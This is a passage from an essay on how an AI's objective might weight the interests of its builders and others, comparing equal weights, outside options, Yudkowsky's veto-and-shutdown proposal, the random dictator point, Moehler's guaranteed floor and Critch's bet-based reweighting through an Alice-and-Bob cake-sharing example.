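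The designers could fix this by counting only what each person wants for themselves. But then the five people who care about animals couldn't protect them, because that concern wouldn't count. So the designers can't use concern for others to protect the powerless and also prevent selfish people from benefiting from that concern, unless they give the powerless a weight of their own.

### An altruistic builder

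Dai challenges the moral argument by asking whether Yudkowsky's proposal is about altruism or about cooperation, bargaining and politics. If it's only about altruism, the builder could have the AI follow the builder's own extrapolated wishes, since an altruist already wants what is good for everyone. Dai thinks the cooperative reading is more relevant because the builder doesn't get to decide alone whose losses matter.

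If Dai is right, the main reason to give everyone a place in the objective is to avoid a fight, as in the argument from power. But an altruist can have other reasons. Alice may be wrong about what is good for Bob, or less generous than she thinks. If the robot follows only her wishes, Bob's share depends on her staying right and generous. Giving Bob a weight of his own protects him even when she isn't, which matters to him whether or not he can threaten her.

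Yudkowsky describes a case in which sharing control would trouble an altruist. Suppose 90% of people, even after careful thought, would approve of a world where it is legal to create artificial people and hurt them. A builder who gives every living human equal weight would then bring about that world, against the builder's own moral judgement. The artificial people would have no weight because they aren't principals. Equal standing among the principals can therefore conflict with equal concern for everyone the AI affects. Following the builder's own values would avoid this conflict if those values really are better, but every builder believes that about their own values.

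### Mixed proposals

Since outside options only limit the weights, a compromise is possible. Take the case where Alice can get 25 alone and Bob can get nothing. The main candidates give:

| Rule | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| equal weights, and Alice leaves | 25 | 0 |
| equal weights, but nobody gets less than their outside option | 25 | 10 |
| a minimum of 6 for Bob, then the Nash solution | 26 | 8 |
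| the Nash solution | 27.5 | 5 |

**Equal weights subject to outside options.** This approach uses power only to set a minimum. Alice gets the 25 she could get by baking alone, but her power brings her nothing beyond that. The main weakness is that she has no reason to prefer the deal to baking alone, so in practice the parties would need to add a small margin for her. She also still gains by exaggerating what she could get alone.

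Yudkowsky proposes a stricter version for a superintelligence. The builders first work out what everyone on Earth would want, with equal weights. The project's contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, then hold a single vote on whether to go ahead. If they reject the plan, the builders start again, leaving out any part of a person's wishes that would ignore everyone else if that person had the power. The contributors vote once more, and if they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

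The contributors can refuse a plan but can't edit it. Yudkowsky also wants them to vote without strategic reasoning, so that they reject a plan because it is too horrible and not because they hope for a better one. In the cake example, Alice couldn't refuse 20 just because she can get 25 alone. Powerful people would give up much of their bargaining power under this rule but keep a veto, which he defends with the words "Our own power may not be used against us".

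**Equal chances as the starting point.** Another idea is to replace the real outside options with equal ones. At what Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the *random dictator* point, each party has some chance of deciding everything. If the chances are equal, Alice and Bob each expect 15, and bargaining from there leads to the split.

In a note on Arbital from 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with showing that this starting point is dangerous. Bostrom's *parliamentary model*, in which delegates for different moral views bargain over decisions, originally used it. Suppose 99% of people would use total control to create a heaven worth 1 to everyone, and 1% sincerely want to create a hell worth −100 to everyone but themselves. For the majority, a random dictator is worth

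0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

They would prefer a world worth 0, so the 1% can demand every resource in return for not creating hell. Giving each person an equal share of resources doesn't solve this by itself, because the 1% could still do as much damage per unit of resources. The starting point must also limit what people may do to each other with their shares, and equal standing alone doesn't provide those limits. Even if the parties agree on limits, Alice with her oven still has to be willing to accept the result.

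**A guaranteed floor with bargaining above it.** Moehler (2010), in *The (Stabilized) Nash Bargaining Solution as a Principle of Distributive Justice*, proposes meeting everyone's basic needs first and letting relative bargaining power decide the rest. If Bob's basic needs are worth 6 to him, bargaining starts from 25 for Alice and 6 for Bob, and Bob ends up with 8 instead of the 5 he would get from the ordinary Nash solution.

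The floor protects Bob only if some policy can meet his basic needs and still give Alice enough to stay. If his basic needs were worth 12, any policy that met them would give Alice less than 25, and she would leave. In one such case, where both people are below their minimum and cooperation can't produce enough to lift them both to it, Moehler's rule uses the ordinary Nash solution.

Moehler defends the floor by arguing that people need a minimum standard of living before they have an interest in stable long-term cooperation. This reasoning suits a negotiation between rational bargainers, but it doesn't justify a floor for infants or animals, since nobody needs their cooperation. The argument from risk would justify one. Moehler also assumes that the members of a society can agree on what the minimum is and how to measure it, which would be much harder for two nations with different standards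 of living.

In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls considers a related principle, which guarantees a minimum and then maximises the average above it. He regards it as the strongest rival to his own view that inequalities should benefit the worst-off as much as possible. Moehler's rule also has a floor, but above it the outcome depends on bargaining power instead of total benefit. If the floor is 6 and Alice's outside option is 25, maximising the average gives Alice and Bob (25, 10), which is better for Bob than the bargain.

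The parties could start with equal weights and let Critch's rule shift them toward whoever predicts more accurately. This can make equal starting weights acceptable to a stronger party. In the bet on the cake's colour, they give Alice and Bob an expected utility of 27 each, by their own beliefs. Alice prefers this to the 25 she can get alone, and Bob prefers it to the 10 he could have had at most without the bet.

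But they are equal only when they sign. If Alice can still leave when the cake turns out green, the robot still has to give her 25, and Bob gets at most 10 from a cake he expected to have to himself. The full bet therefore requires her to give up the outside option that made her strong. If she does, and the weights keep changing, whoever has better forecasters has an advantage that equal starting weights don't remove.
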